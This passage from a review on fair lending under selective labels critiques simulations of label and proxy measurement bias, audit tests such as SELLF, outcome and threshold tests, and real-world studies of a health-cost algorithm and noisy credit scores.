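Lee and colleagues generate 20,000 applicants and divide them into quarterly rounds (eight, according to their table of settings). In the first quarter, the lender sees an outcome for everyone and trains a logistic regression. After that, it sees outcomes only for the people it accepts and updates the model every quarter.

The lender's budget each quarter is 80% of the number of applicants who would repay. Of 2,500 applicants, 1,125 (45%) would repay, so it can make 900 loans. Even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would have to reject 225 applicants who would repay, giving it a false negative rate (FNR) of 20%. No real lender could set its budget this way, because it doesn't know how many applicants would repay.

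Between 60% and 80% of the budget goes to applicants whom the model is confident about. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the uncertain ones:

- The naive method follows the model and never explores.
- Naive exploration also lends to a random sample of the uncertain applicants.
- Weighted exploration samples from the same people but favours those with a higher predicted chance of repayment.
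- Uncertainty-aware exploration samples at random from applicants whose 95% confidence interval includes the cut-off.
- The counterfactual method doesn't set aside loans for exploration. It trains the model on an objective that includes an estimated value for rejected applicants.

Lee and colleagues tried three strengths of each of six biases, three sizes for the confident share, three amounts of exploration and five random seeds. They report 10,935 combinations, but their formula, 3⁶ × 3 × 3 × 5, gives 32,805. The reported total is exactly a third of that, so perhaps one of the settings did not vary. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results that vary one bias at a time, but it leaves unclear which combinations went into the pooled results.

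Lee and colleagues distinguish six sources of uncertainty, and their exploring methods deal with three: whether the model is the best one, how precise each prediction is, and what rejected applicants would have done. The methods don't address the biases in the data. For faulty measurements, Lee and colleagues recommend fixing the data at the source.

The three-band lender shows why a confidence interval doesn't reveal label bias. B's middle band has 300 old records, with an estimated repayment rate of 56% and a 95% interval of 50.4% to 61.6%. The interval includes the 60% cut-off, so the uncertainty-aware method would explore. But if the clerks keep making the same errors, exploration only narrows the interval around 56%. With 30 exploratory loans a round, the interval's upper end falls just below 60% after ten rounds, and the lender stops exploring.

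### Results for each type of bias

Lee and colleagues measure every gap against true repayment. Without bias, all five methods perform similarly. When moderate label bias is combined with a moderate real difference in repayment, the counterfactual method reduces the gaps much more than the others. Its advantage grows when only label bias increases. The other four methods still perform similarly, so the three that explore do little more about label bias than the one that doesn't.

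The appendix follows each bias over time at its maximum strength. The label bias column also covers the setting with a real difference in repayment, because Lee and colleagues describe the two together.

| Measure | Label bias or real difference in repayment | Proxy measurement bias | Interaction bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate gap | Counterfactual method moves towards parity | Counterfactual method moves away from parity | Gap persists under every method |
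| FPR gap | Counterfactual method reduces it | Weighted exploration has the smallest gap | Substantial under every method |
| FNR gap | Unstable, and can overshoot parity | Unstable, and can overshoot parity | Paths move apart |
| Profit | Weighted exploration at or near the top, counterfactual method lowest | Same | Same |

A sixth setting in the generator, "interaction bias", combines group membership with income, and its meaning matters for the last column.

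When all the settings are pooled, the counterfactual method's selection gaps form two clusters, one close to zero from label bias and a long tail of large gaps from proxy measurement bias. A lender that didn't know which bias it had would therefore take a considerable risk by using this method. Weighted and uncertainty-aware exploration have smaller and more consistent gaps than the naive method.

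FNR gaps vary most, and no method prevents large ones. The counterfactual method has the widest spread. Some of this variation may be chance, because the FNR is calculated only from people who would repay. If the two groups are equally large and the lender makes 900 loans a round at the precision of the 2023 model, chance alone gives the FNR gap a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, versus 1.9 for the selection gap and 1.6 for the FPR gap. Averaging over five seeds would reduce all three. But chance can't explain paths that steadily move apart.

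### A smaller gap can be good or bad

The counterfactual method's results in the first column of that table need separate interpretations for label bias and for a real difference between groups. Equal selection rates have different consequences in the two cases because label bias misrecords repayment, while a real difference changes who repays.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the records show 450 repayers in one and 250 in the other. The lender follows the budget rule, splits its loans equally between the groups, and always picks the best applicants from each group.

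| What the records mean | Loans per group | FNR, first group | FNR, second group | Defaults, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias: 450 would repay in each group | 360 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Real difference: 450 and 250 would repay | 280 | 38% | 0% | 30 |

Equal selection also produces equal error rates under label bias. If there is a real difference between the groups, however, equal selection reverses the FNR gap, and the lender turns down good applicants in the first group while lending to people in the second who default. This is one way a method could overshoot parity on FNR while its selection rates improve.

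The results for accuracy fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues report that the counterfactual method almost eliminated the accuracy gap when labels were wrong, but that the naive method had the smallest gap when the difference in repayment was real.

A real difference between groups can still be unfair. Adriaensen and colleagues, who adapted the generator to yes-or-no features, treat both settings as departures from the label that a fair world would produce, so they represent both with a single parameter. That suits their purpose, but Lee and colleagues compare decisions with actual repayment, which requires separate conclusions for the two settings.

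In a single-round test, Adriaensen and colleagues also combined label errors with a group difference that they treated as legitimate. When given the correct error rate, their method removed only the part of the gap that the errors caused. The methods designed to equalise selection removed the legitimate part too.

### Why the proxy results are hard to interpret

According to Lee and colleagues, the counterfactual method moves away from parity under proxy measurement bias because errors in the income data carry over into its estimates. The method values rejected applicants by their predicted chance of repayment, so if recorded incomes are too low, those predictions can be too low as well.

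This can't be the whole explanation, because the lender seems to know which group each applicant belongs to. Lee and colleagues include group membership in the data the lender sees, and their label bias results also suggest that the lender knows it. Under label bias alone, a model that ignored group membership would have no systematic gap, as in the 2023 experiments, but the gaps Lee and colleagues report grow as label bias increases.

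A model that uses group membership can cancel a constant shift, as with the scores that were 20 points too low, and the random forest in the 2023 experiments did so in a single round. So the widening gap must also depend on something else in the lender's procedure. Possible causes are the missing outcomes for rejected applicants, incomplete training and the counterfactual objective itself.

According to the public documentation of *BiasOnDemand*, the generator by Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, any nonzero shift replaces true income with the proxy. This adds the shift and the noise at once, so comparing "off" with "on" can't separate their effects.

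The noise is the same for both groups, so it also differs from the kind of proxy measurement bias that makes one group's scores less reliable. It should make the model less accurate for everyone without favouring either group. Running the simulation once with a tiny shift, which adds almost nothing but noise, and once with the full shift would separate the effects of the noise and the shift. The 2023 experiments included a shift of 0.1, but Lee and colleagues used only shifts of 0, 1 and 2.

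The results also don't show that one bias is worse than the other, because the largest shifts differ in relative size. The largest label shift is 4, or 0.8 standard deviations of the hidden score in the 2023 settings. The largest income shift is 2, slightly less than half a standard deviation of income.

The documentation changes the meaning of the interaction results more. Lee and colleagues call this setting "interaction proxy bias" and interpret the diverging FNR paths as a limit on how well their methods can handle corrupted proxies. But Baumann and colleagues define this bias as historical bias on the label that lowers the outcome for high-income people in the affected group. If the simulation follows this definition, the income records are accurate, and these people really do repay less often than others with the same income.

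A simple logistic regression would fit such a pattern poorly. It can lower the whole group's scores, but it can't lower only the high earners' scores unless someone adds a separate income term for each group. It will therefore tend to score the group's low earners too low and its high earners too high. This could produce persistent gaps in error rates even without any recording error, so the diverging FNR paths are weak evidence about proxy measurement bias.

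### What the counterfactual method optimises

Lee and colleagues assign a value to rejections as well as acceptances. The gain on a repaid loan is u, and the loss on a default is v. Accepting an applicant is worth u if they repay and −v if they default. Rejecting an applicant is worth u if they would have defaulted and −v if they would have repaid.

If an applicant repays with probability p, accepting them has the higher expected value when

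pu − (1 − p)v > (1 − p)u − pv

This simplifies to p > ½ for any u and v. A lender that earned 40% on a repaid loan and lost the full amount on a default would need a repayment probability of 71% to break even, so this definition of value would favour many loans that lose money.

The objective that they print for training is different. It uses a soft decision D, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the predicted probability p increases:

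D × [Yu − (1 − Y)v] + (1 − D) × [pu − (1 − p)v]

Here the second term calculates the value of a rejected applicant as though the lender had made the loan. The table shows how the value of a rejection changes as the model's prediction rises, with u = 0.4 and v = 1.

| Predicted chance of repayment | Value under the definition | Value in the printed objective |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.02 | −0.58 |
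| 50% | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The definition rewards the model for predicting lower repayment for people it rejects, but the printed objective rewards it for predicting higher repayment for them, whether or not they would repay.

If the code follows the printed objective, some of the method's success under label bias could come from a built-in tendency to raise predictions for rejected applicants. This would help a group that false labels had pushed below the cut-off. It would also raise predictions for a group whose repayment was actually lower, which fits the method's movement towards parity in both settings. It doesn't explain the divergence under proxy measurement bias. Training the same model with each formula and comparing the results would test this explanation.

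The first term needs an outcome Y for everyone, including people who never got a loan, because the soft decision D is never exactly zero. Lee and colleagues don't explain what value they use for people without loans. If they use the simulated outcome, the method has an advantage that no real lender could reproduce, because a lender wouldn't have those outcomes.

### Does the fairer method cost money?

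In the main text, Lee and colleagues write that the counterfactual method reduces gaps without reducing profit. They find that it earns less when there is no bias, but that this disadvantage soon becomes an advantage as label bias increases. In the appendix, however, they describe it as consistently the least profitable method, and its profit per quarter is the lowest of the five methods. Weighted exploration ranks first for profit in nearly every setting.

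The two statements can't both hold for label bias unless they come from runs with different settings. The difference in profit may be modest, since all the profits in the main comparison lie between 6 and 7 on a normalised scale, but the claim that fairness doesn't reduce profit is not secure. The improvement in fairness under label bias is better supported, because both the main text and the appendix report it.

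Profits at different strengths of label bias may also not be comparable. In the 2023 generator, the repayment cut-off c is the average recorded score, so when label bias lowers that average, more people in both groups truly repay. If Lee and colleagues kept this rule, stronger label bias would also have given the lender more applicants who would repay and a larger budget. Comparisons between methods at the same strength of bias would still be valid.

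### Which group, and how many quarters?

Lee and colleagues define A = 0 as the disadvantaged minority and A = 1 as the advantaged majority in their problem setup. But the equations in their appendix apply every bias to A = 1, and Baumann and colleagues confirm in their documentation that the generator works this way. The simulated errors therefore harm the group described as advantaged in the main text.

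The direction of the gaps is also unclear. The appendix subtracts the selection rate of A = 1 from that of A = 0 and treats negative values as a disadvantage for A = 1. This interpretation is correct for FNR but backwards for selection rates, because the difference is positive when A = 1 gets fewer loans.

These labels don't affect the size of a gap or whether it moves towards zero, so the rankings of the methods are unaffected. But claims that a method accepts more people from the minority, or overshoots in their favour, need checking against the plotted data.

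The table of settings also omits variation in group size, and this omission matters more for the paper's argument. The paper starts from the premise that lenders have fewer records for marginalised groups and are therefore less certain about them. The generator can leave out members of one group, but the table doesn't include this option. If the groups were equally large, as in the 2023 experiments, the lender began with the same number of records for each, and the sweep would provide little evidence about whether uncertainty-aware exploration helps a small group.

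The main text also describes ten quarters, while the table shows only eight. The lender sees everyone's outcomes in the first quarter, so it learns from selective outcomes in the remaining seven or nine. The discrepancy shouldn't change which way a path moves, and profits settle after the first few quarters. But it does affect the final gaps, especially when a path is still moving away from parity. The simulation covers at most two and a half years, too short to show where such paths end.

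### Both errors at once

The detailed results cover one bias at a time, and the pooled results mix all the combinations, so neither isolates the effect of label bias combined with proxy measurement bias. Baumann and colleagues tested combinations of real differences and recording errors in the same variable and found that the effects accumulated. They did not report a test with errors in both income and repayment.

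In the three-band example, the combined effect of the two errors isn't the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the credit bureau again places a quarter of B's high-band and middle-band applicants one band too low, while clerks mislabel some of B's repayers. The lender estimates repayment separately for each group, using past loans from every band.

| Errors affecting group B | Estimated repayment, recorded middle band | B's FNR |
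|---|---|---|
| Misplaced applicants only | 76% | 21.6% |
| 20% of repayers mislabelled only | 56% | 45.5% |
| Misplaced applicants and 20% mislabelled | 61% | 21.6% |
| 22% of repayers mislabelled only | 55% | 45.5% |
| Misplaced applicants and 22% mislabelled | 59% | 59.1% |

With 20% of repayers mislabelled, the credit bureau's error prevents most of the damage that the clerks cause to group B, because the strong applicants it wrongly places in the middle band keep that band's repayment rate just above the 60% cut-off. With 22% mislabelled, the rate falls below the cut-off and everyone in the band loses their loans, including those strong applicants, so the two errors together do more harm than either would alone.

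Correcting only one error can therefore make things worse for B. If the bureau corrected its scores in the 20% case while the clerks kept making mistakes, the middle band's estimate would drop from 61% to 56%. The lender would then stop lending to that band, and B's FNR would rise from 21.6% to 45.5%. Without exploration, it would stay there even if the clerks later stopped making mistakes.

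## Can an institution detect the two biases in its own records?

Researchers who run a simulation can compare every decision with true repayment, but a real lender has only its own files. It may find hints of proxy measurement bias there, but it can't use them to distinguish label bias from a real difference in repayment between groups.

### Testing only the accepted applicants

Suppose the three-band lender checks for equal opportunity. It lists the applicants it knows to be creditworthy, because they repaid, and calculates the share of them it accepted in each group. That share is always 100%, since the lender only learns that someone repays by giving them a loan. The measured gap between the groups is therefore zero, however many qualified people the lender rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves this in Proposition 3.1. After the clerks' old errors, the lender's true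 FNR is 45.5% for B and 13.6% for A, but this audit shows no gap.

Two other common comparisons do show a gap, but it is misleading. Qualification parity compares the share of each group that would repay, and accuracy parity compares the share of decisions that are correct. Among all applicants, 66% of each group would repay. If the clerks have stopped making errors, the lender decides correctly for about 78% of A's applicants and 66% of B's. But among accepted applicants, both measures equal the repayment rate, which is then 90% for B and 81.4% for A, so the lender would wrongly conclude that B's applicants are more creditworthy and that it judges them more accurately.

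A lender can also close this gap in repayment rates without fixing the underlying problem. If it lent to 67 people from B's low band and still rejected the whole middle band, B's accepted applicants would repay at 81.4%, the same as A's, but B's false negative rate would still be 42%.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The lender could instead predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, and include the predictions in its audit. The result then depends on how good the predictions are. Let r be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and let e be the average error in its predictions for those people, which is negative if the predictions are too low. For qualification parity, Theorem 3.2 in the paper gives

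observed gap = true gap + (r_A e_A − r_B e_B)

Suppose the three-band lender's new labels are accurate, but it uses its old records to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid. It predicts 168 repayers in B's middle band and 72 in the low band, when 210 and 90 would have repaid. Adding the 360 people who did repay, B appears to be 60% qualified. The lender rejects 60% of B and underestimates their repayment rate by 10 points, which produces a false gap of six points.

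For accuracy parity, the formula subtracts the bracketed term instead of adding it. For equal opportunity, it multiplies each group's true acceptance rate among qualified people by 1 − re/s, where s is the share of the group that appears qualified. This factor is 1.1 for B. A's predictions are correct, so only B's figures change.

| Measure | A | B, true | B, filled in | True gap | Observed gap |
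|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would repay | 66% | 66% | 60% | 0 points | 6 points |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 78% | 66% | 72% | 12 points | 6 points |
| Share of qualified people accepted | 86.4% | 54.5% | 60% | 31.8 points | 26.4 points |

Predictions that are too low make B look less creditworthy than it is, and make the lender look fairer than it is.

The paper also gives conditions that keep the true gap within a chosen limit. For the first two measures, the true gap stays within the limit if the observed gap and the part due to prediction errors are each at most half the limit. The lender can't see its prediction errors for rejected people, so the paper uses inverse weights to estimate them from accepted people. This doesn't work if the lender has always used the same cut-off.

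One step in the proof needs repair. It limits only how far the predictions can be too high, but the guarantee also requires a limit on how far they can be too low, as they are in this example. Adding a matching lower limit would probably fix the proof.

The labels of accepted applicants also have to be right, because the formula doesn't account for errors in them. If the clerks keep recording a fifth of B's repayers as defaulters, B appears to be 52.8% qualified. These recording errors produce the entire observed gap of 13.2 points.

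### An algorithm that limits the hidden gap

SELLF, the learning algorithm in the same paper, is designed to limit both the observed gap and the prediction errors. One model predicts the outcomes of rejected applicants. A second model makes the decisions and learns from the rewards they bring over many rounds. The second model's reward falls when the observed gap exceeds half the limit. It also falls when accepted and rejected applicants become too different, because the predictions for rejected applicants are then less reliable.

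The paper tests SELLF in three simulations based on real data: loans with FICO scores, bail decisions with the Compas data, and places on a preparatory course for ENEM, Brazil's national school exam. Each run starts with funds of 1,000 and limits the gap to 5 percentage points. The table shows the average gap in percentage points and then the final funds.

| Method | Loans: equal opportunity | Bail: accuracy parity | Course places: qualification parity |
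|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness goal | 38 / 1,625 | 9 / 999 | 15 / 1,220 |
| Three fairness methods that measure the gap among accepted people | 30–41 / 1,627–1,630 | 6–13 / 758–1,000 | 14–18 / 1,162–1,211 |
| Fairness method that sees everyone's outcome | 5 / 1,157 | 8 / 920 | 12 / 1,069 |
| SELLF | 3 / 1,246 | 5 / 991 | 12 / 1,132 |

In the loan simulation, the three methods in the second row always measured a gap of zero, so they behaved much like the method with no fairness goal. SELLF kept the gap within the limit (5 points in the paper's text, 3 in its table) but earned only 246 on top of its initial funds, compared with 625 for the method with no fairness goal. It did better than the method with full information partly because it accepted more people. In the course simulation, no method reached the limit because students' starting points and ageing affected their results more than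 the decisions did.

The penalty for separating accepted from rejected applicants needs careful tuning. In a test on loans with accuracy parity, a weak penalty let the observed gap drift away from the true gap. A penalty that was too strong made the lender accept too many people and produced the largest true gap of all the settings.

The algorithm reduces the gap by changing whom the lender accepts, so it is more than an audit. A lender that can't experiment with its decisions couldn't use it, and the paper leaves a version for historical data to future work.

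### Comparing how accepted applicants perform

The outcome test checks for a double standard. If a lender's borrowers from B repay more often than those from A, the lender may be accepting only exceptionally good applicants from B. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, trace the test to the economist Gary Becker, who proposed it in 1957, and suggest that it has become popular because it is simple and intuitive. It also requires no information about rejected applicants.

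If the new labels are accurate, the test detects the damage from the clerks' old errors. B's borrowers repay at 90% and A's at 81.4%, which correctly suggests that the lender is stricter with B. But if the clerks are still making errors, B's recorded rate is 72%, so the lender would conclude that it was too lenient with B and might raise B's cut-off further.

Under proxy measurement bias with accurate labels, B's borrowers repay at 82.8% in the example with misplaced applicants, 1.4 points above A's rate. This is weak evidence that the records understate the quality of B's borrowers. With 625 borrowers from B and 700 from A, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the lender would need about nine rounds of data to distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

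Comparing borrowers within a band works better. In the recorded middle band, B repays at 76% and A at 70%, a difference the lender could detect after about two rounds. But label errors can hide it. If clerks also recorded 8% of B's repayers as defaulters, both groups would appear to repay at 70% in the middle band. In the high band, B would appear to repay at 83% and A at 90%, and the lender couldn't tell whether this was a recording error or a real difference.

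### When the averages differ without bias

The average repayment rate of accepted applicants depends on both the cut-off and how far above it they are. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, describe how this can make the outcome test misleading. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a lender accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. One group's borrowers repay at 71% and the other's at 64%, although the lender treats both groups identically.

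The same thing can happen in the three-band example. Suppose all records are accurate, but B has 600 people in the high band, 100 in the middle and 300 in the low band. The lender accepts 70% of each group. Of B's borrowers, 87.1% repay, compared with 81.4% of A's, because more of B's borrowers come from the high band.

*Decision System Engineering* simulates evaluators who overrate one group, underrate the other, and accept the top 10% of all candidates. The accepted members of the underrated group have an average success probability of 34.1%, compared with 17.7% for those of the overrated group. Under the outcome test, this gap is evidence of bias against the underrated group. That conclusion is correct here because the evaluators are biased and the two groups have the same distribution of quality.

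The objection comes from a separate formula in the paper, which assumes no bias. If a group's true quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its scores have standard deviation s, and the evaluator accepts scores above τ, the average quality of those accepted is

μ + (σ²/s) × h((τ − μ)/s)

where h is the height of the normal curve at a point divided by the area to its right. Suppose the bar is 60 and, in both groups, σ is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If one group averages 50 and the other 55, the accepted members average 62.9 and 64.9. The second group outperforms the first even though everyone faced the same bar.

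Simoiu and colleagues' solution, the threshold test, estimates the cut-offs and the distributions of risk together. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results. Gaebler and Goel object that the threshold test's estimates depend heavily on the chosen statistical model and that the data alone can't determine them.

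### Adding the acceptance rate to the test

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test. They count a lender as stricter with B only if it accepts a smaller share of B's applicants and B's borrowers repay more often.

Suppose the lender uses the same cut-off for both groups. If B's applicants are generally less likely to repay, the lender accepts a smaller share of them, and those it accepts repay less often. If B's applicants are generally more likely to repay, the lender accepts a larger share of them, and those it accepts repay more often. Neither case combines a lower acceptance rate for B with a higher repayment rate among those accepted, so finding both suggests that the lender uses a higher cut-off for B.

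The proof assumes that B's share of applicants with a given chance of repayment either only rises or only falls as that chance increases. Gaebler and Goel found this roughly true in data on loans, law school applicants, defendants and police searches. They also simulated decisions with known cut-offs on the same data. When the combined test was conclusive, it was nearly always right, while the outcome test alone often suggested bias against the group the decision-maker favoured.

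The table applies both tests to the three-band lender. It accepts 70% of A, whose borrowers repay at 81.4%.

| Situation | B's acceptance rate | B's recorded repayment rate | Outcome test alone | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old label errors, accurate new labels | 40% | 90% | Stricter with B | Stricter with B |
| Continuing label errors | 40% | 72% | More lenient with B | Inconclusive |
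| Proxy measurement bias, accurate labels | 62.5% | 82.8% | Stricter with B | Stricter with B |
| No errors, more of B in the high band | 70% | 87.1% | Stricter with B | Inconclusive |

The combined test avoids both wrong answers but still misses the harm from continuing label errors. Gaebler and Goel state that the test needs unbiased outcomes.

The test's result under proxy measurement bias also needs careful interpretation. The lender applies the same 60% standard to both groups' recorded bands, so it has no double standard in Gaebler and Goel's sense. Misplacement makes B's records less informative, which violates the assumption behind the test. The result correctly suggests a problem with how the lender selects from B, but the cause is misplacement, so investigating loan officers for prejudice would not find it.

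Extra noise in one group's scores can even reverse the combined test's result. In the earlier example of two equally good groups, one with noisier scores, suppose the bar is 45 instead of 60. After shrinkage, the lender accepts 71% of the better-measured group, with an average true quality of 54.3, and 76% of the noisier group, with an average of 52.9. Because the better-measured group has the lower acceptance rate and the higher average quality, the combined test would suggest discrimination against it. Gaebler and Goel warn that their test may fail when one group is much easier to assess than the other.

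### Data bias profiles

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a way to look for biases without outside data. Their "data bias profile" has three measures:

- Underrepresentation is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- Label bias is the "separation difference", which measures whether a model ranks recorded successes above recorded failures less well for the disadvantaged group.
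- "Proxies" here are features that reveal group membership, and the measure is the 0.5-to-1 score from their label-flipping experiments.

The profile therefore has no measure of proxy measurement bias. Ceccon and colleagues leave errors in features to future work.

They tested the measures by adding each problem to their datasets in increasing amounts. Each measure responded to its own problem and stayed fairly stable when they added the others, except that the separation difference barely changed on Compas. They also used the profile to predict whether removing a revealing feature would help. Removing one helped on Adult with marital status as the protected attribute, where the features strongly reveal the group, but made almost no difference on Folktables, where they don't.

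The separation difference is the hardest measure to interpret. Write A⁺B⁻ for the probability that the model ranks a recorded repayer from A above a recorded defaulter from B. Then

separation difference = ½ [(A⁺A⁻ − B⁺B⁻) + (A⁺B⁻ − B⁺A⁻)]

The table shows its value in the three-band example, assuming that the lender has outcomes from every band and counts ties as half.

| What affects B's records | Model sees only the band | Model also sees the group |
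|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clerks misrecord a fifth of repayers | 0 | 0.13 |
| A fifth fewer people really repay in each band | 0 | 0.13 |
| Bureau misplaces a quarter of the top two bands | 0.06 | −0.04 |

If the model can't tell the groups apart, random label errors don't change the measure. The measure compares the scores of the two groups' recorded repayers, and these errors leave the spread of B's scores across the bands unchanged. This might help explain the weak result on Compas, where the features reveal little about group membership. It can't be the whole explanation, because the measure rose on Folktables, whose features reveal about as little.

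The second and third rows are identical, so a high value could come from either false labels or a real difference. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell which from the data alone. They also set no thresholds for how much bias is too much, and recommend the profile only for comparing datasets.

Selective labels cause a further problem because the lender's training data reflect its own decisions. After one round in which equal numbers apply from each group and the lender accepts 700 people from A and 400 from B, the underrepresentation measure is 27 percentage points. The measure correctly shows that B is scarce in the data, but the lender's own rule caused the scarcity.

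### How far could the audit be wrong?

An institution that can't correct its audit can still calculate how wrong the audit might be. The three-band lender knows that 360 of B's borrowers and 570 of A's repaid, but it doesn't know how many of the 600 people it rejected from B or the 300 from A would have. B's FNR could be anywhere from zero, if none of those 600 would have repaid, to 62.5%, if all of them would have. A's could be anywhere from zero to 34.5%. The records are therefore consistent with either group having a much higher FNR than the other.

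Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of calculation, known as sensitivity analysis. The user states which errors are possible and how common they might be, and the program finds the smallest and largest disparities consistent with the data. In one test, they trained a model on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and outcomes were missing for up to 5% of people, the true disparity could be as large as the measure allows.

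That range is a worst case, and extra knowledge narrows it. For example, a lender knows the group and the model's prediction for each rejected applicant. But an assumption made for convenience also narrows the range, so Fawkes and colleagues advise running the analysis with few assumptions first to see which ones affect the result most. They found demographic parity the least sensitive to these errors, which is expected because it doesn't use outcomes.

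Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 benchmark datasets that researchers use and judged that 69% had biased outcome labels and 85% had selection bias.

### Outside data that would separate the biases

To tell the possible causes apart, the lender needs evidence that is independent of its clerks, its credit bureau and its past decisions. The table shows what three such checks would find in the three-band example if only one cause made B's records look wrong.

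| Check | Label bias | Proxy measurement bias | Real difference in repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare recorded defaults with payment dates | Many of B's "defaulters" repaid | Records match | Records match |
| Measure creditworthiness from a second source | Bands match | Some of B's applicants belong in a higher band | Bands match |
| Lend to a random sample from each band and verify the outcomes | B repays as often as A | B repays more often than A in the lower bands | B repays less often than A |

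Checking the labels may be the cheapest of these. If the clerks are still making errors, the lender has 112 recorded defaulters among B's 400 borrowers, 72 of whom actually repaid. The lender would find about 13 mistakes in 20 of these files and none in 20 from A. It should also check some recorded repayments, in case clerks have been lenient with A.

When no record of the true outcome exists, as with job performance, Ceccon and colleagues recommend collecting several labels and choosing among them with the help of experts in the field. For example, an employer could compare performance reviews with sales figures. If women had lower reviews than men but equal sales, the employer would have reason to check the reviews for bias.

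Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence, because they may share an error. Two managers with the same prejudice will give similar ratings, and two credit bureaus may both leave out informal loans. *Decision System Engineering* shows that comparing judges can't reveal a bias they share, but having them repeatedly judge cases with known answers can. A bank could give its clerks invented loan files, identical except for the borrower's sex, and compare how often they record a default for men and for women.

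Exploration is the most direct source of outcomes for rejected applicants, but differences between loan officers can sometimes replace it. Gaebler and Goel describe earlier research that used the near-random assignment of cases to decision-makers. Suppose one officer accepts only B's high band and another also accepts the middle band. For every 1,000 similar applicants, the second officer makes 300 more loans and gets 210 more repayments. The extra borrowers repay at 70%, above the 60% cut-off, so the first officer is too strict.

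This comparison needs accurate labels too. If clerks record a fifth of the repayers as defaulters, the extra borrowers appear to repay at only 56%, and the strict officer seems right. The comparison also needs officers who differ in strictness, so a lender that applies one automated rule to everybody can't use it.

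## What has been observed in real lending, hiring and policing?

Most studies of real institutions measure a disparity at a single point in time. Of five prominent studies on health care, mortgages, hiring and policing, three did this and two simulated a feedback loop on real records. None followed a system in use through successive rounds of retraining to see whether the gap grew, leveled off or shrank.

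### A health algorithm that predicted costs

The clearest measurement of label bias comes from US health care, where hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

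The algorithm used predicted medical costs as a measure of each patient's health need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs later averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care and distrust of doctors are among the likely reasons. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

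Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which gave them a measure of health that didn't depend on spending. They then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

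Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same features, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, such as the cost of emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

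The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The features hadn't changed, so most of the bias must have come from the label. The test favoured the new label because it partly predicted the conditions that the test counted. The test also used existing data, so Obermeyer and colleagues didn't observe what happened after a hospital adopted the new label.

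Selective labels played little part here because insurers record costs for patients whether or not they enrol. A feedback loop is still possible, since this year's costs help to predict next year's. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes raise spending on primary care and prevent some expensive emergencies, so enrolment could raise or lower a patient's next score.

### Noisier credit scores

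In *How Costly is Noise*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found the extra-noise form of proxy measurement bias in US mortgage lending. They used credit records for 50 million people to test how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to repay, so they counted someone as a defaulter if that person fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying.

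The study measured how reliably the score ranked people who repaid above people who defaulted, on a scale from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. Reliability was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 items in people's credit reports, but training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight did little to reduce the gap. About half of the gap came from the contents of the credit reports. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts.

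The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. One possible reason is that minority and low-income applicants have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict. If so, this part of the gap reflects a real difference between the groups, and more complete credit files wouldn't remove it.

To estimate the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson fitted a model of a lender that combines the credit score with other information and allows for the noise in each. In this model, the standard deviation of the errors in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. If the scores had been equally precise, the approval rate for minority applicants would have risen by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would have come from fewer rejections of creditworthy people. The approval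 rate for low-income applicants would have risen by only 0.8 points. Lenders approved about 35% of each disadvantaged group, which is a fairly high bar. When the bar is high, shrinking noisy scores towards the average lowers a group's approval rate.

The lenders didn't seem to hold minority applicants to a stricter standard. US regulators periodically examine how much banks lend in lower-income areas, and banks lend more there just before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used these extra loans to estimate how often borrowers at the edge of approval default. The rates were similar, at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. This resembles the three-band lender with misplaced applicants.

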